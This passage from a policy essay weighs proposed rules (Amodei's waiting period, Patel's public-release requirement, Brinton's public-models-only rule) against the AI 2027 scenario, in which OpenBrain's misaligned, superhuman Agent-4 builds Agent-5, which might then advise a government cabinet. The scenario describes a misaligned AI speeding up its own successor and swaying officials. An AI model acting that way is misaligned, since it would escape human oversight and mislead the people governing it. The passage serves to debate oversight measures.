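Several people have proposed rules to limit this. Dario Amodei suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026) would also require the model to be available to the public for at least 90 days first (*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*). Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their internal research.

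In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September 2027 and uses it to build Agent-5 within about two months. Amodei's rule would have barred that use for the first two to three months, delaying Agent-5 until early 2028. Patel's rule would also have required OpenBrain to release Agent-4 to the public, giving rival laboratories and watchdogs at least 90 days to test it before OpenBrain could use it to build Agent-5. But the public would have had access to a misaligned AI that was superhuman at AI research, the kind of release that worries the employees Mills interviewed. Giving early access to outside testers whom the company doesn't choose would avoid some of that danger.

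Patel's rule would also leave a gap that matters more for persuasion than for research, because it restricts which models a company may use to build a successor but not which models may advise officials. OpenBrain could finish Agent-5, keep it from the public and still offer it to the cabinet. To close the gap, a government could refuse advice from any model that its critics hadn't had 90 days to examine.
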